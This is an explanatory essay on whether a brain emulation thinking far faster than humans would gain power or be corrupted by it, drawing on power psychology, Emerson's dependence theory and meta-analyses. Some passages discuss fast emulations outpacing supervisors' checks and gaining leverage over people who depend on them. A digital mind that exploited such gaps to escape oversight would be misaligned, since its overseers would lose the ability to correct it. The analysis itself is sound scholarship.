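# Whether a cognitive speed advantage confers psychological power

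## Fast minds, power and the question

A brain emulation is a working copy of a particular human brain, running on a computer. Nobody has yet built one of a human being, but writers on future technology have discussed the idea for decades, and many expect that an emulation could think hundreds or thousands of times faster than a living person. In social psychology, power means roughly control over things that other people want or need. Many psychologists hold that having power makes people act more boldly, take more risks and sometimes attend less to those around them. Some writers on emulation have concluded that a very fast emulation would change in the same way, and for the worse. Whether that follows depends on what about power changes people, and on whether thinking fast provides it.

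### Emulations and the speed ratio

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) is an early and detailed account of how brain emulation might come about. The economist Robin Hanson supposed that neuroscientists learn how small units of the brain, such as synapses or single cells, change state as they interact, but still don't understand how the whole brain is organised. They then take a brain apart, record the state and connections of every unit, and rebuild it as a computer model. A programmer can move software to a new machine without understanding how the software works, and Hanson thought a brain might be moved in the same way. The copy, which he called an upload, would respond to the same inputs with the same sort of outputs as the original.

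Hanson granted that some people would doubt that such a copy feels anything. There is little point in asking about the psychology of power in a copy that only mimics a person, so "emulation" here covers only copies that think and feel as the person would. That is a demanding assumption. Hanson expected that slightly flawed copies would go mad, for instance because the modellers failed to capture how hormones regulate emotion, and a copy with faulty emotions might not respond to power as people do.

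Kaj Sotala, a researcher on digital minds, points out that an emulation can move to more powerful hardware, while a biological brain cannot. Sotala cites an estimate that running an emulation at ordinary human speed would most likely take between 10^18 and 10^25 operations per second, a wide range that mainly reflects how little is known. Any computing power beyond the amount required can be used to run the emulation faster. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, assumes that the cost of running an emulation rises roughly in proportion to its speed, up to about a million times human speed, and takes 1,000 times as typical.

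The speed ratio is the subjective time that passes for the emulation per unit of outside time. At 1,000 to 1, an outside second lasts nearly 17 subjective minutes, and a ten-second spoken sentence lasts about 2.8 hours. A colleague who steps out for a five-minute coffee is gone for three and a half days. An outside day lasts 2.7 years, and an outside week lasts 19 years.

Speeding up a mind does not speed up anything else. Hanson expected the world to seem sluggish to fast uploads, and the Earth to feel bigger, because messages would take subjectively longer to cross it. In his later book he calculates that two emulations running at 1,000 times human speed can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if they are within 15 kilometres of each other. Light takes a ten-thousandth of a second to travel that distance and back, which to them is a tenth of a second, close to a human reaction time.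 Physical action is also limited, because a body that can keep up with a mind running at 260 times human speed must be tiny, about 7 millimetres tall.

### The inference from "power corrupts"

*How Power Affects People* (Guinote, 2017), a review of the psychological research, gives the historian Lord Acton's famous 1887 line as "power corrupts, and absolute power corrupts absolutely". If a fast emulation is a person with an enormous advantage over everybody else, the line seems to imply that the emulation will be corrupted.

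Acton wrote about power, but the emulation has an advantage in speed, which leaves a gap in the argument. A chess champion has an enormous advantage over nearly everyone at the board, and nobody expects this to make her a tyrant. Closing the gap requires showing that being much faster is a kind of power, affects the mind as power does, or eventually leads to power.

Few writers state the argument this directly. In 1994, Hanson made only part of it. He thought that differences in speed and in bodies might produce strong social hierarchies, and that some uploads might be "gods" in comparison to others, but he drew no conclusion about their characters. In the same article he describes pirates stealing copies of uploads and torturing them into slave labour, so he evidently did not think that being an upload was enough to make someone powerful. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains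 Take Over the World?* states explicitly that uploads might become very powerful, because they could think much faster than biological humans and because copying could turn one of them into a vast population.

Roger Dearnaley's essay *3. Uploading* (2023), part of a series on AI and ethics, comes closest to the full inference. Dearnaley argues against the assumption that an uploaded human would be safe because it has human values. He replies that someone can have human desires without caring about other people's, and gives Stalin as an example. He quotes Acton and warns that with even mildly superhuman abilities, a very moral person risks becoming a "micromanaging prescriptive autocrat". His list of the advantages of digital minds begins with running "a lot faster", followed by backups, duplication, the merging of similar copies, faster communication and self-improvement.

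Some of Dearnaley's worry is about people who were already dangerous before they were scanned, and whose new abilities give them more scope to do harm. Acton's line applies instead to the worry that a new position will corrupt decent people, because it is a claim about how power changes people. In *Interpersonal Power*, the management scholars Sturm and Antonakis insist on the same distinction for ordinary powerholders. Corrupt people may seek power, so power may not be the cause of corruption among the powerful.

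Dearnaley's most alarming cases also involve much more than speed. He imagines an upload with the morals of Stalin and an IQ of 10,000, and dictators who impose their will on both virtual and real worlds. A mind that is only fast may be in a very different position. One reader suggested in reply that troublesome uploads "can just be powered down", or at least copied less often.

People connected emulation with the psychology of power before Dearnaley's essay. The Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, asked for a survey of what academics knew about people in powerful positions, and Gwern wrote *Notes on the Psychology of Power* in response. In the comments, readers related the findings to what powerful uploads might do.

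### What counts as power

The word "power" covers several things that usually occur together. Nadia, a bookkeeper in an accounting office, can close accounts in an hour that take her colleagues a day. This is a *capability asymmetry*, meaning she can do much more than they can, but it doesn't by itself give her control over anything they want. Their manager, Paul, is slow with figures but sets everyone's pay and hours. He has *structural power*, which is actual asymmetric control over resources that other people value. If he believes that nobody listens to him, he still has a low *sense of power*, which is a person's own perception of being able to influence others and their outcomes. The staff admire Nadia and think little of Paul, so she has higher *status*, meaning respect and esteem in the eyes of others. If she also has savings and a standing offer from another firm, she has *independence*,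 or freedom from other people's influence. This leaves Paul with little hold over her but doesn't give her any over him.

One of these positions can turn into another. If clients would leave without Nadia, and the firm could not replace her, the firm has become *dependent* on what she controls. Sturm and Antonakis credit the sociologist Emerson with the idea that A becomes more powerful as B becomes more dependent on A. Status can also turn into power. In *When, why, and how do powerholders “feel the power”?*, Tost (2015) imagines that Pat, a respected member of a team, gives a colleague, Sandy, an unwelcome order. Sandy may obey to win the approval of Pat or of the team, which looks up to Pat. If Sandy cares about neither, Pat has status but no power.

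Tost defines power as asymmetric control over valued resources, which she says is the definition social psychologists use most. Sturm and Antonakis find it too narrow, since a police officer who walks into a bar in uniform changes how people behave without giving or withholding anything. They define power as having the discretion and the means to enforce one's will over others asymmetrically, and they count expertise among the means. Tost replies that persuasion, charm and argument can influence people, but that getting one's way with people who remain unpersuaded always depends on controlling something they value, which may be information or expertise.

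This dispute matters less for a fast emulation than one might expect, because both definitions allow superior knowledge to count as a source of power. Both also require that the knowledge give its owner leverage over somebody. Sturm and Antonakis further require discretion, or latitude of action, which an emulation could easily lack. A mind that works only on the tasks it receives may have formidable means but no latitude.

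Bertrand Russell's older definition of power, "the production of intended effects" (*Power*, 1938), does not refer to other people. Roughly, someone who brings about many of the things they intend is more powerful than someone who brings about few. Russell admitted that the comparison is often impossible. For example, if two artists both want to paint well and get rich, and one paints well and the other gets rich, there is no way to tell which has more power.

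On Russell's definition, speed is power almost automatically. An emulation that fits 19 years of thought into an outside week will carry out far more of its intentions in that week than a person at ordinary speed. But the advantage is limited, because many intentions depend on processes that faster thinking doesn't speed up. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, a thought experiment about a room in which time runs faster than outside, applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that gives the overall speedup when only part of a job gets faster. If a fraction *p* of a project is thinking, and thinking becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If thinking takes up 90 per cent of the project and the rest is waiting for concrete to set or for people to answer letters, a mind 1,000 times faster finishes about ten times sooner.

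Pratto (2020) proposes a modern definition similar to Russell's, in which power is the possibility of meeting one's goals. It depends on both what a party can do and what its surroundings allow. It is also absolute, so a castaway alone on an island could have more or less of it. Speed would improve only what a party can do, so a fast mind on a sealed server would still have very few opportunities to use its abilities.

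Speed can be called power in Russell's sense, the production of intended effects, but that does not show that speed corrupts. Psychologists who report that power changes people have mostly meant control over things others value. Using the same word for both does not make their findings apply to Russell's kind of power. Someone who argues that speed is power, and that power corrupts, has probably changed the meaning of "power" halfway through. The phrase "personal power" makes this mistake easier to make, because Tost uses it for Russell's broad ability while other psychologists use it for independence.

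### Approach-inhibition theory

The best-known account of how power changes people is a theory of motivation. *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, 2003) builds on the psychologist Jeffrey Gray's earlier distinction between a behavioural approach system and a behavioural inhibition system. The approach system draws a person toward rewards and opportunities. The inhibition system acts as an alarm that interrupts what the person is doing, heightens vigilance and causes unpleasant feelings. Keltner and colleagues reasoned that power activates the approach system by bringing more rewards and freedom, while lack of power activates the inhibition system by exposing people to threat, punishment and social constraint. They predicted the following differences between people with more and less power.

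| | More power | Less power |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling | Positive | Negative |
| Attention | To rewards | To threat, punishment, other people's interests, and whatever in oneself bears on other people's goals |
| Thinking | Automatic | Controlled |
| Conduct | Disinhibited | Inhibited in company |

Automatic thinking means relying on habit and rules of thumb instead of deliberate checking, and is unrelated to how fast a brain runs. The table does not list corruption as a separate effect, but corruption can arise from a combination of the listed effects. A person who pursues rewards, feels little restraint and has no pressing reason to consider other people's interests will sometimes harm those interests. Even in the theory, this is not inevitable. Psych Safety's *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, a summary of the 2003 paper, lists accountability and threats to the stability of a hierarchy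 among the things that restrain the powerful.

Guinote has since revised the theory, keeping the approach system but dropping the emphasis on pleasure and good mood. In her version, power makes people want their goals more strongly and pursue them more readily. Those goals may come from the person's role, character or culture, or from the task at hand. Power would make people more effective at being selfish or conscientious, whichever they already were, which is a much less pessimistic view than Acton's. The evidence is mixed on how large and reliable any of these effects are.

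Keltner and colleagues attribute the changes to rewards and freedom, and speed guarantees neither. An emulation that spends its subjective years on work somebody else has chosen, and would be deleted for refusing, lives amid threat and constraint however fast it thinks. The theory predicts that it would show the effects in the right-hand column of the table, including close attention to the interests of whoever can delete it. A "power corrupts" argument based on approach-inhibition theory therefore needs facts about the emulation's circumstances as well as its speed.

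### Is speed power, does it feel like power, does it lead to power?

Whether speed is power depends mostly on how power is defined. Speed is power under Russell's definition, within the limits that Amdahl's law sets, but not under the control definition, because a fast mind that controls nothing people need has no power over them.

Whether speed *feels like* power is a psychological question that no definition can answer. Tost gives reasons to doubt that structural power and the sense of power match one to one, and people who hold power sometimes feel powerless. People without structural power might also feel powerful. The review chapter *Power: Past Findings, Present Considerations, and Future Directions* distinguishes the causes of a sense of power from its effects on thought, emotion and behaviour. The causes it lists include experiences, words and physical manipulations, as well as a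 person's structural position. Perhaps thinking faster than everyone else in the room can also make someone feel powerful. But *It's All About Power*, which presents a German version of a standard questionnaire, describes the sense of power as the perception of one's ability to influence others. A person can perceive that others are slow without perceiving an ability to influence them.

Whether speed *leads to* power is a question about economics and institutions. Hanson expects emulation managers to run fast, faster emulations to show many marks of higher status, and speeds to cluster into something like a class system. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* concludes that a human would gain surprisingly little from a room where time runs fast, but that emulations could use a speedup quite effectively because most of the human's handicaps would not apply to them. None of this requires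 speed to affect character directly. A fast emulation could gain control first and change afterwards, as a person might after a promotion.

The answers matter for proposals to rely on human-like minds. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) proposes a plan for safe AI that depends on imitating a particular human, and *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) includes whole brain emulation among the possible sources of labour for safety work. Such proposals are attractive because people have long experience of judging one another's characters, and an emulation should start with the character of the person whose brain it copies. Dearnaley thinks the reverse, that only well-aligned AI could keep uploads honest. In the discussion of the 2025 imitation plan, one participant gave "power corrupts" as a reason to fear uploading even carefully selected people.

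If running fast changes people, choosing the person carefully guarantees much less, and overseers would have little time to notice the change. A decent official might need six months in a powerful post to become domineering. At 1,000 times normal speed, six subjective months pass in under four and a half hours.

The right precautions also depend on what causes the damage. If the cause is control over others, overseers can run a trusted person very fast, as long as other people control the budget, the decisions and the off switch. If outpacing everyone is enough to cause the damage, those measures would not help, and slower or shorter runs would make more sense. And if speed tends to turn into control, withholding control at the start will not be enough, because a fast adviser whom everyone has come to depend on has power even without formal authority.

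## The view that power effects require control over others

On the strictest view, power changes people only when they control something that others want. If a fast emulation lacked such control, any change in its character would need an explanation other than power. Defenders of this view must believe that the changes never happen without control, but they can accept that control doesn't always corrupt, since plenty of managers stay considerate.

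### Power as another person's dependence

The clearest basis for the view comes from sociology. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) objected to treating power as a personal trait. A foreman may give orders to his crew and take them from the plant manager, so calling him powerful means little unless we specify whom he has power over.

Emerson started from dependence. A depends on B more when A cares more about goals that B can help or hinder, and less when A can easily reach those goals elsewhere. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and it exists even while A is asking for nothing. Emerson then set each party's power equal to the other's dependence:

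- power of A over B = dependence of B on A
- power of B over A = dependence of A on B

The difference between the two powers is A's power advantage, which can be negative. Emerson left personal skills out of these equations because a skill that matters in one relation may be useless in another.

Suppose a company scans a tax lawyer, Ilse, and runs the emulation on its own machines at 1,000 times human speed. The project that needed her has ended, and nobody asks her anything. The company wants nothing that she could grant or withhold, so it barely depends on her, and she has almost no power over it. She wants to keep running, and only the company can run her, so she depends on it almost completely. This puts her at a large power disadvantage.

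Slowing Ilse to human speed would change none of this, because the company would still want nothing from her. Speeding her up further might make her position worse. If the cost of running an emulation rises with its speed, as Hanson assumes, fewer other hosts could afford to take her in. Every wait for an answer from her managers would also feel longer to her.

Speed matters in Emerson's equations only when it affects how much one party depends on another. If the company learns on Monday that it must answer a huge tax claim by Friday, and no human firm could finish in time, it depends heavily on Ilse. The deadline gives her power over the company, even though she thinks no faster than she did on Sunday.

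Emerson thought that unbalanced relations tend to shift, and he listed four changes that would restore balance. The weaker party can care less about what the stronger one provides, or find another source of it. The stronger party can come to care more about something the weaker one provides, or lose its alternatives, as an employer does when the workers form a union. Thinking fast might help Ilse plan for any of these changes, but she gains power only if one of them happens.

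Emerson also wrote that weaker parties often change their own values so that obeying hurts less, which leaves the balance of power unchanged. He suggested that this might explain submissiveness in people of low caste and the way children absorb their parents' rules. Ilse has more than five subjective years in a weekend to adjust in this way, so her character might well change quickly to accommodate the company.

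### Titles, esteem and real money

Tost argues that power comes only from control over resources, because only control over something people value can make them comply when they aren't persuaded. How far they comply depends on how complete the control is and how much they want the thing. If power could come from another source, a fast mind might have it without controlling resources.

Authority is no exception, even though people obey the holder of an office. Tost doubts that a title without control over resources could make unwilling people obey. The case of Pat and Sandy shows that status is no exception either. Ilse could be the most admired tax lawyer in the world and still have no control over a company that didn't care what she thought of it.

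Tost's list of resources ranges from money and physical safety to affection. The list is so long that almost anything that gets an unwilling person to comply will count as a resource, which is partly why counterexamples are hard to find. Her argument is a good guide to who has power, but it does not show that control over others causes the psychological effects of power.

Experiments with real stakes come closer to showing that. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, appointed some participants as leaders and let them decide how much money they and their followers would receive. Because the experimenters made the appointments, the results cannot be due to corrupt people seeking the job. Leaders could choose to raise their own pay at their followers' expense, with every 5 units for the leader costing the followers 6. The researchers varied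 the number of followers and the range of options. In the first study, with 478 participants, having more followers and having more options each predicted more corrupt choices. In the second, with 240, honest leaders at first made fewer antisocial choices, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

The researchers explain the effect with a simple model. A leader who takes an amount *x* gets satisfaction equal to

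*L* + *lx* − *k*(*p*) × max(*x* − *n*, 0)

Here *L* is the leader's starting money, *l* is the gain from each unit taken, and *n* is the most that social norms allow the leader to take. The term *k*(*p*) is the discomfort from each unit beyond the norm, which shrinks as power, *p*, grows. If each unit is worth 5 to the leader and the discomfort is 6, the leader stops at the norm. If power lowers the discomfort to 4, the leader takes as much as possible.

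Bendahan and colleagues define *p* by the number of people the leader can affect and the leader's discretion. Ilse affects nobody, so on this model nothing would dull her discomfort at breaking a norm. But the experiment is limited evidence for the strict view. Leaders with more options may take more because they can, without any change in character. The experiment also included nobody who had extraordinary ability but no followers, so the results cannot show that ability alone has no such effect. Even if control matters, the strict view still needs a reason to think it is necessary.

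### An adaptation to ruling

Evolution might supply that reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) that humans may have evolved to be corrupted by power. People do something they sincerely believe is for the good of others, and other adaptations then turn the result to their own benefit. His example is a young revolutionary who honestly thinks that the tribe's rulers are corrupt and that everyone would gain from their removal. Once in charge, he finds that it seems right to take many wives and to give his own children more of the meat, though he never planned to. Some of his ancestors did the same and left more descendants.

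An accurate emulation would inherit any such response along with the rest of the brain, but evolved responses depend on cues that ancestors could perceive. Yudkowsky doesn't list the cues for this one, but plausible candidates are that others defer to you, you decide who eats, you have allies, and your rivals dare not retaliate. Nobody's ancestors thought a thousand times faster than their neighbours, so natural selection had no chance to shape a response to that. Ilse sees no one obeying her or asking for a share of anything, so her situation is more like an exile's than a chief's.

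One of Yudkowsky's own experiences complicates this. After a journalist wrote a hostile article about him, he wrote his own account of the experience. It occurred to him that he could tell only his side and make the journalist look bad, and that nobody would challenge him. The thought alone gave him an intense rush of pleasure, which he recognised and resisted. This may fit the strict view, since he did have some control over the journalist's reputation. But he may have been thrilled by the prospect of getting away with something.

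If impunity is the cue for power effects, a speed advantage could provide some of it. An emulation running 1,000 times faster than its supervisor would experience about six weeks between hourly checks, which is much looser supervision than having a manager at the next desk. But an emulation that can't affect anyone can do little that would otherwise be punished.

The evolutionary account is speculative. Yudkowsky conceded that readers might call it a just-so story, and that hunter-gatherer bands tend to stop any one man from rising too far above the others, which would have left fewer chiefs for selection to act on. The account gives a fair reason to doubt that speed itself triggers corruption, but a weaker reason to think that only control over others does.

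### Influence and independence

Being unobserved is a form of independence that involves no influence over anyone. In *Differentiating Social and Personal Power*, Lammers, Stoker and Stapel (2009) proposed that influence and independence should affect people differently, because influence involves a person with others while independence separates a person from them. They therefore expected the two to have opposite effects on stereotyping (judging individuals by their group) but similar effects on approach (the readiness to pursue rewards and act). They reported both patterns in an experiment in which 113 people recalled past experiences, and in a large field study.

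In these results, people who recalled only being free of others became as bold as people who recalled controlling others. If the results had held up, they would have counted against the strict view by showing that boldness does not require control.

Mayiwar and Lai (2019), in *Replication of Study 1 in “Differentiating Social and Personal Power”*, repeated the experiment with 295 people. The effects on approach did not replicate. As in the original, people who recalled influence stereotyped less than people who recalled independence, but the effects were considerably smaller, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. FORRT's *Differentiating Social and Personal Power*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt and describes the outcome of this one as "mixed".

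*Social and Personal Power*, an invited reply from the original team, argues that the new results largely support the old ones. It attributes the weaker stereotyping results to an unreliable measure, and the missing effects on approach to a change in the instructions. Both explanations are possible. The reply also counts as a success the finding that influence and independence again led to similar levels of approach. But the levels would also be similar if neither had any effect, so this is poor evidence that either kind of power makes people bolder.

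Another reason to check the original is that its third author, the Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel, fabricated data. Levelt, who chaired the investigation, counted 55 fraudulent papers among Stapel's 137 publications and found serious evidence of fraud in another ten. According to Univers' *Levelt* (2012), the earliest fraud the investigators could confirm dates from 2004, so a paper from 2009 falls in the suspect period. Scientific American reported that Stapel also gave colleagues invented data that exactly suited their studies, so the paper's data could be fabricated even if his co-authors were honest.

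The first author, Joris Lammers, responded on his university page that he had collected all the data reported there himself or personally overseen their collection, as quoted in Univers' *All research done by Stapel under scrutiny* (2011). He was unsure about one article, which he had left off the page and did not name. The journal's page for the 2009 paper shows no retraction notice, and Lammers and others later reused its data. This is mildly reassuring but doesn't establish who collected the data. The replication is a stronger reason to discount the original effects, regardless of who wrote the paper.

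Because so little is left of the effects on approach, the experiment neither refutes nor supports the strict view. The distinction between influence and independence is still useful for asking which of the two a fast mind would have. Speed gives Ilse some independence from colleagues, because she can now do work alone that she would once have had to share for lack of time. In Emerson's terms, she is her own alternative source of help. She gains no such independence from the company, because she can't produce a second computer by thinking.

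Even real independence might not bring influence. In *Does Influence Beget Autonomy?*, Leach, Weick and Lammers pooled new data from 298 people with earlier data from 498, including those from the 2009 experiment. Participants recalled an episode in which they had a lot or a little of one kind of power or, in some samples, a neutral episode. They rated how much influence and autonomy they had in that episode. People who recalled being free of others' control did not report significantly more influence than people who recalled a neutral event, such as buying groceries. People who recalled being controlled by others reported less influence than the neutral group, and about as little as people who recalled having no control over others.

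In a further survey of 266 students, the two kinds of power were only weakly correlated (0.21), and the link was stronger among people with less power. Because these findings rely on ratings of remembered events and of the students' own lives, they show how the two kinds of power tend to go together but not which causes which. They suggest that an emulation under tight control would probably feel that it had little influence, but that one that had escaped such control would not necessarily feel influential.

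Independence may still affect how a person sees others. *The effects of social vs. personal power on universal dimensions* (2023) reports an experiment in which 377 people gave their impressions of either the rich or the poor. Independence led to more stereotyped judgements of warmth, while influence had a different effect. Stereotyping is very different from corruption, but a defender of the strict view would still have to explain or dismiss this kind of change.

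People's expectations are a poor guide to whether power effects require control over others. *Exploring Negative Beliefs About Power* reports four studies with 2,744 participants, which found that, overall, people associate both influence and independence with immorality. In one study, participants imagined either powerful or powerless people, and expected the powerful to lie, cheat and serve themselves more. This association alone may lead a reader to expect bad behavior from an emulation that nobody can keep up with, whether or not it controls anything.

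### Knowledge that somebody wants

The most serious objection to the strict view is that it wrongly separates ability from control. Knowledge and skill are resources that give a person power over anyone who wants them, and a fast mind has more of them to offer than a slower one.

Psychologists have long recognised this kind of power. French and Raven (1959), in *The Bases of Social Power*, distinguished five sources of one person's power over another:

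- *Reward power* comes from the belief that someone can provide rewards.
- *Coercive power* comes from the belief that someone can punish.
- *Legitimate power* comes from accepting that someone has a right to give orders.
- *Referent power* comes from identifying with someone, or wanting to be like them.
- *Expert power* comes from the belief that someone has special knowledge.

Each of the five kinds of power depends on something in the mind of the person who yields to it. Expert power increases with the knowledge that person attributes to the expert, which they probably judge against their own knowledge as well as an absolute standard. A client who follows an attorney's legal advice yields to expert power, as does a stranger who follows a villager's directions.

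The villager who knows the way to the next town has some power over a lost stranger, though knowing the way takes no unusual ability. Ilse knows more tax law than any living person but has no such power, because nobody is asking her. Expert power depends on someone feeling a need for knowledge and believing that the expert has it. Ability helps only by affecting that need or belief. Emerson thought his idea of dependence covered most, if not all, of French and Raven's list. A defender of the strict view can therefore accept the objection's premise that knowledge can become power, while holding that it does so only once someone wants it.

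Expert power is also narrow. It affects what people do only by first changing what they believe. French and Raven expected it to be limited to the expert's field, apart from some halo effect. They noted that some renowned physicists had recently found, "quite painfully", that their authority did not extend to international politics. They also thought that trying to use expert power outside its range tends to undermine it. If the company consults Ilse about its tax claim, she gains a say over that claim, but she would gain a say over hiring only if people believed she understood hiring too.

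Legitimate power could give a fast mind broader influence. French and Raven include intelligence among the characteristics that a culture may treat as giving someone the right to direct others. In a society that believed the cleverest should decide, fast emulations might acquire authority even when nobody needed their advice. That authority would still come from other people's values, so the same minds would lack it in a society that saw them as equipment.

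The company also depends less on Ilse if it can get the same knowledge elsewhere. With a human expert, this usually means finding and paying another one, but with an emulation it may only mean starting a second copy. If a thousand fast tax lawyers will all answer the same question, each has little leverage, however brilliant, unless they agree to refuse together. A single fast mind in a slow world is in a much stronger position, but only because the people who need it have no alternative. The strict view could be right even if speed nearly always produced such dependence.

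French and Raven chose to study power from the side of the person who yields to it, so their work doesn't show whether expert power changes the expert. Only evidence about experts can show whether being needed for their knowledge makes them bolder or less considerate.

Their examples point to a difficulty for the strict view. Suppose the company sends Ilse's old memos to a government ministry without telling her, and the ministry comes to rely on them completely. By Emerson's definition she now has considerable power over the ministry, since she could win large concessions by threatening to stop writing. But she still believes nobody reads her work, so it is hard to see how this power could make her bolder or more selfish. If control changes people, it must do so at least partly because they know they have it.

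## The view that feeling powerful is enough

Suppose a manager tells Ilse that the ministry decides every tax case based on her memos. She believes it, but nobody there opens them. In Emerson's sense, she has no power over the ministry. But if power changes people through what they believe about their own position, the false story should make her bolder, just as a true one would.

On this view, feeling powerful causes the psychological effects of power, and controlling others matters only because it usually makes people feel powerful. The most modest version is that a false belief that one has control has the same effects as a true one. A stronger version is that the feeling can come from anything, including being far more capable than everyone else. If the stronger version is right, speed alone might change Ilse, even if she knew she controlled nobody.

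### The Sense of Power scale

Researchers usually measure the feeling with the Personal Sense of Power Scale, which the psychologists Anderson, John and Keltner published in 2012. Respondents rate how far they agree with eight statements. *The Source of Power Matters*, a study of men in a military setting, lists them all. Four express power, such as "I can get people to do what I want" and "If I want, I get to make the decisions". The others express a lack of it, such as "My wishes do not carry much weight".

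The statements can refer to relationships in general or to a particular one. *It's All About Power* reports that Anderson and colleagues found people's sense of power in one type of relationship, such as friendship, to be only moderately related to their sense of power in another. Ilse might therefore feel powerful with the other emulations on her server and powerless with the company. Anyone who thinks the feeling is what matters has to explain which of these two feelings would determine how she treats a stranger.

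An employee who makes the decisions in a negotiation may feel powerful without holding a formal post, and a parent may feel powerless in front of a child. But Tost cites evidence that people usually judge their own power fairly accurately. Most people who score high on the scale probably have some power, so their scores alone can't show whether they act differently because they feel powerful or because they have control.

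### Remembering power

Experimenters have tried to produce the feeling of power without power itself. In *From Power to Action*, Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee (2003) asked some participants to write about an incident in which they "had power over another individual or individuals". They defined power as controlling whether somebody got something they wanted, or being in a position to evaluate them. Other participants wrote about an incident in which somebody had such power over them. Everyone then did tasks that seemed unrelated to the essay.

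In one experiment, participants wrote essays recalling either having power or being in someone else's power, then sat at a desk where a fan blew unpleasantly in their face. Nobody had said whether they could touch it. Of the 26 people who had recalled having power, 18 (69 per cent) moved the fan, unplugged it or turned it off, compared with 14 of the 33 (42 per cent) who had recalled being in someone else's power. The essays about having power also described more action, which might have made their writers readier to act. But when the researchers analysed both features together, people whose essays described more power were more likely to deal with the fan, and people whose essays described more action were less likely to.

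In another experiment, recalling power led people to take more from a shared fund when the task was to take, and to give more to it when the task was to give. The effect looks more like a general push to act than like corruption.

The recall method is supposed to work on people who control nothing at the time, but the fan experiment doesn't quite meet that condition. With the fan blowing, the participants who had recalled power also had to divide lottery tickets between themselves and another person, with a $300 restaurant coupon as the prize. Those who had recalled powerlessness only guessed how the other person would divide them. Galinsky and colleagues added this task to reinforce the memory, but it gave the first group a little real control. They also had an assistant rate how much power each essay described, which doesn't directly measure how powerful the writers felt.

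Psychologists disagree about how reliable such recall effects are. According to Columbia Business School's *The ability to act powerful*, the effects depend on how easily people can recall a time they felt powerful.

An experiment that did not rely on recall better supports the modest claim. Galinsky and colleagues told some participants that they would manage others in building a Lego model, evaluate them and decide how to split a $15 bonus. First, everyone played a hand of simulated blackjack in which they held 16 and the dealer was showing a ten. Twelve of the 13 managers took another card, compared with 11 of the 19 subordinates and 10 of the 17 people in a separate group with no role. The building never took place, so the managers never used their power. Expecting to have it seems to have been enough to make them more likely to take a card, though there were only 13 of them.

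The experimenter had also told the managers that a questionnaire showed they were the best suited to the job, when the roles were actually assigned at random. Their boldness could have come from the promised control or from the compliment. The experiment can't separate these explanations, which limits its use for a question about capability.

### Tost's two forms of psychological power

"Feeling powerful" may also refer to two different things. Tost separates the conscious sense of power from what she calls the cognitive network for power, a set of associations learned from experience that link the idea of power to confidence, decisiveness and action. Activating one part of the network may activate the rest without the person noticing. Researchers have tried to activate it with word puzzles containing "boss" or "executive", and Tost cites a study suggesting that giving advice can activate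 it too. If so, Ilse's work might affect her even if she knew that nobody read it.

Tost doubts that this unconscious route works reliably outside the laboratory. Everybody makes decisions and acts on them all day, so if each decisive act activated the network, nearly everyone would be under its influence nearly all the time. She also argues that a cue has to come and go to have an effect. A stable rank can't work as a cue by itself, and people get used even to an expensive watch. Ilse's speed is as stable as a rank. A human colleague who writes to her every day would remind her of it only once every 2.7 subjective years.

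People learn these associations, so the associations also differ between people and cultures. In one study that Tost describes, expansive postures were associated with power for Westerners but not for East Asians. An emulation would start with the associations the scanned person had learned. Nobody has grown up around minds running at 1,000 times human speed, but many people may have learned to associate power with being the cleverest person in the room.

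Tost, by contrast, expects the conscious sense of power to make people feel responsible. A person who feels powerful may notice that others depend on them, and the resulting sense of obligation makes them more attentive and generous. She cites bargaining games in which one player proposes how to share some money. Proposers became more selfish as the other player's power to retaliate shrank, but became more generous once the other player was completely powerless.

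In Tost's model, people with structural power become bolder and more considerate. The network of associations pushes them towards their own goals, but a sense of responsibility can override that push when other people's needs are at stake. She predicts that feeling powerful will produce more responsibility when the power is real, because real subordinates keep making requests, such as for time off to look after a sick relative. She thinks the recall method tends to hide this effect, since participants write about having power over one person and then deal with someone else.

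If Tost is right, feeling powerful without having control could be worse than feeling powerful because one has it. An emulation that felt powerful only because it outclassed everyone would become bolder, but it would have no dependents to remind it of its obligations. However, Tost offers these ideas as predictions for others to test, and ability has only a supporting role in her model. People who doubt that they can do the job may feel powerless even in a powerful post, so confidence helps to turn control into a sense of power. She does not propose that confident people with no control will feel powerful.

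### Subjective and objective power compared

The main statistical support for the view comes from *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* (2025), by Wei and Jiao, two management researchers at Lanzhou University. They combined 261 effects from 245 samples in 154 papers published between 2003 and 2023. They sorted measures of power into subjective ones, such as the Sense of Power scale, and objective ones, such as rank or a chief executive's formal powers. They also sorted 61 kinds of behaviour into approach (including speaking up, innovating, taking risks and cheating) and inhibition (including silence, withdrawal and compliance).

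| | Subjective power | Objective power |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with approach | 0.233 (154 effects) | 0.093 (39 effects) |
| Correlation with inhibition | −0.160 (63 effects) | +0.088 (5 effects) |
| Share of explained variance in approach | 89% | 11% |
| Share of explained variance in inhibition | 66% | 34% |

Subjective power accounts for 89 per cent of the variation in approach that the two kinds of power explain together, but that explained variation is small. The correlations that Wei and Jiao report imply that the two kinds together explain only about 4 per cent of the variation in approach, and about 4 per cent of the variation in inhibition.

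The effects also varied widely. Wei and Jiao estimated that in 80 per cent of settings the true correlation between subjective power and approach would lie between −0.15 and 0.55, so in some settings people who feel more powerful act less boldly. Culture explains part of the variation, as the link was stronger in countries where people more readily accept unequal power. On the index Wei and Jiao used, China scores 80 and the United States 40, and their estimate implies a correlation roughly 0.16 higher in China. This fits Tost's idea that people learn what power means.

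With subjective and objective measures combined, power had nearly the same correlation with acceptable forms of approach, such as innovating (0.213), as with harmful ones, such as cheating and aggression (0.192). These results give little support to the idea that power mainly encourages harmful behavior.

Wei and Jiao then tested whether objective power affects behaviour by making people feel powerful. Their model had two routes from objective power to behaviour, one through subjective power and one direct. For approach, the effect through subjective power was 0.088, and the direct effect was not significant. This is what one would expect if objective power makes people bolder only by making them feel powerful.

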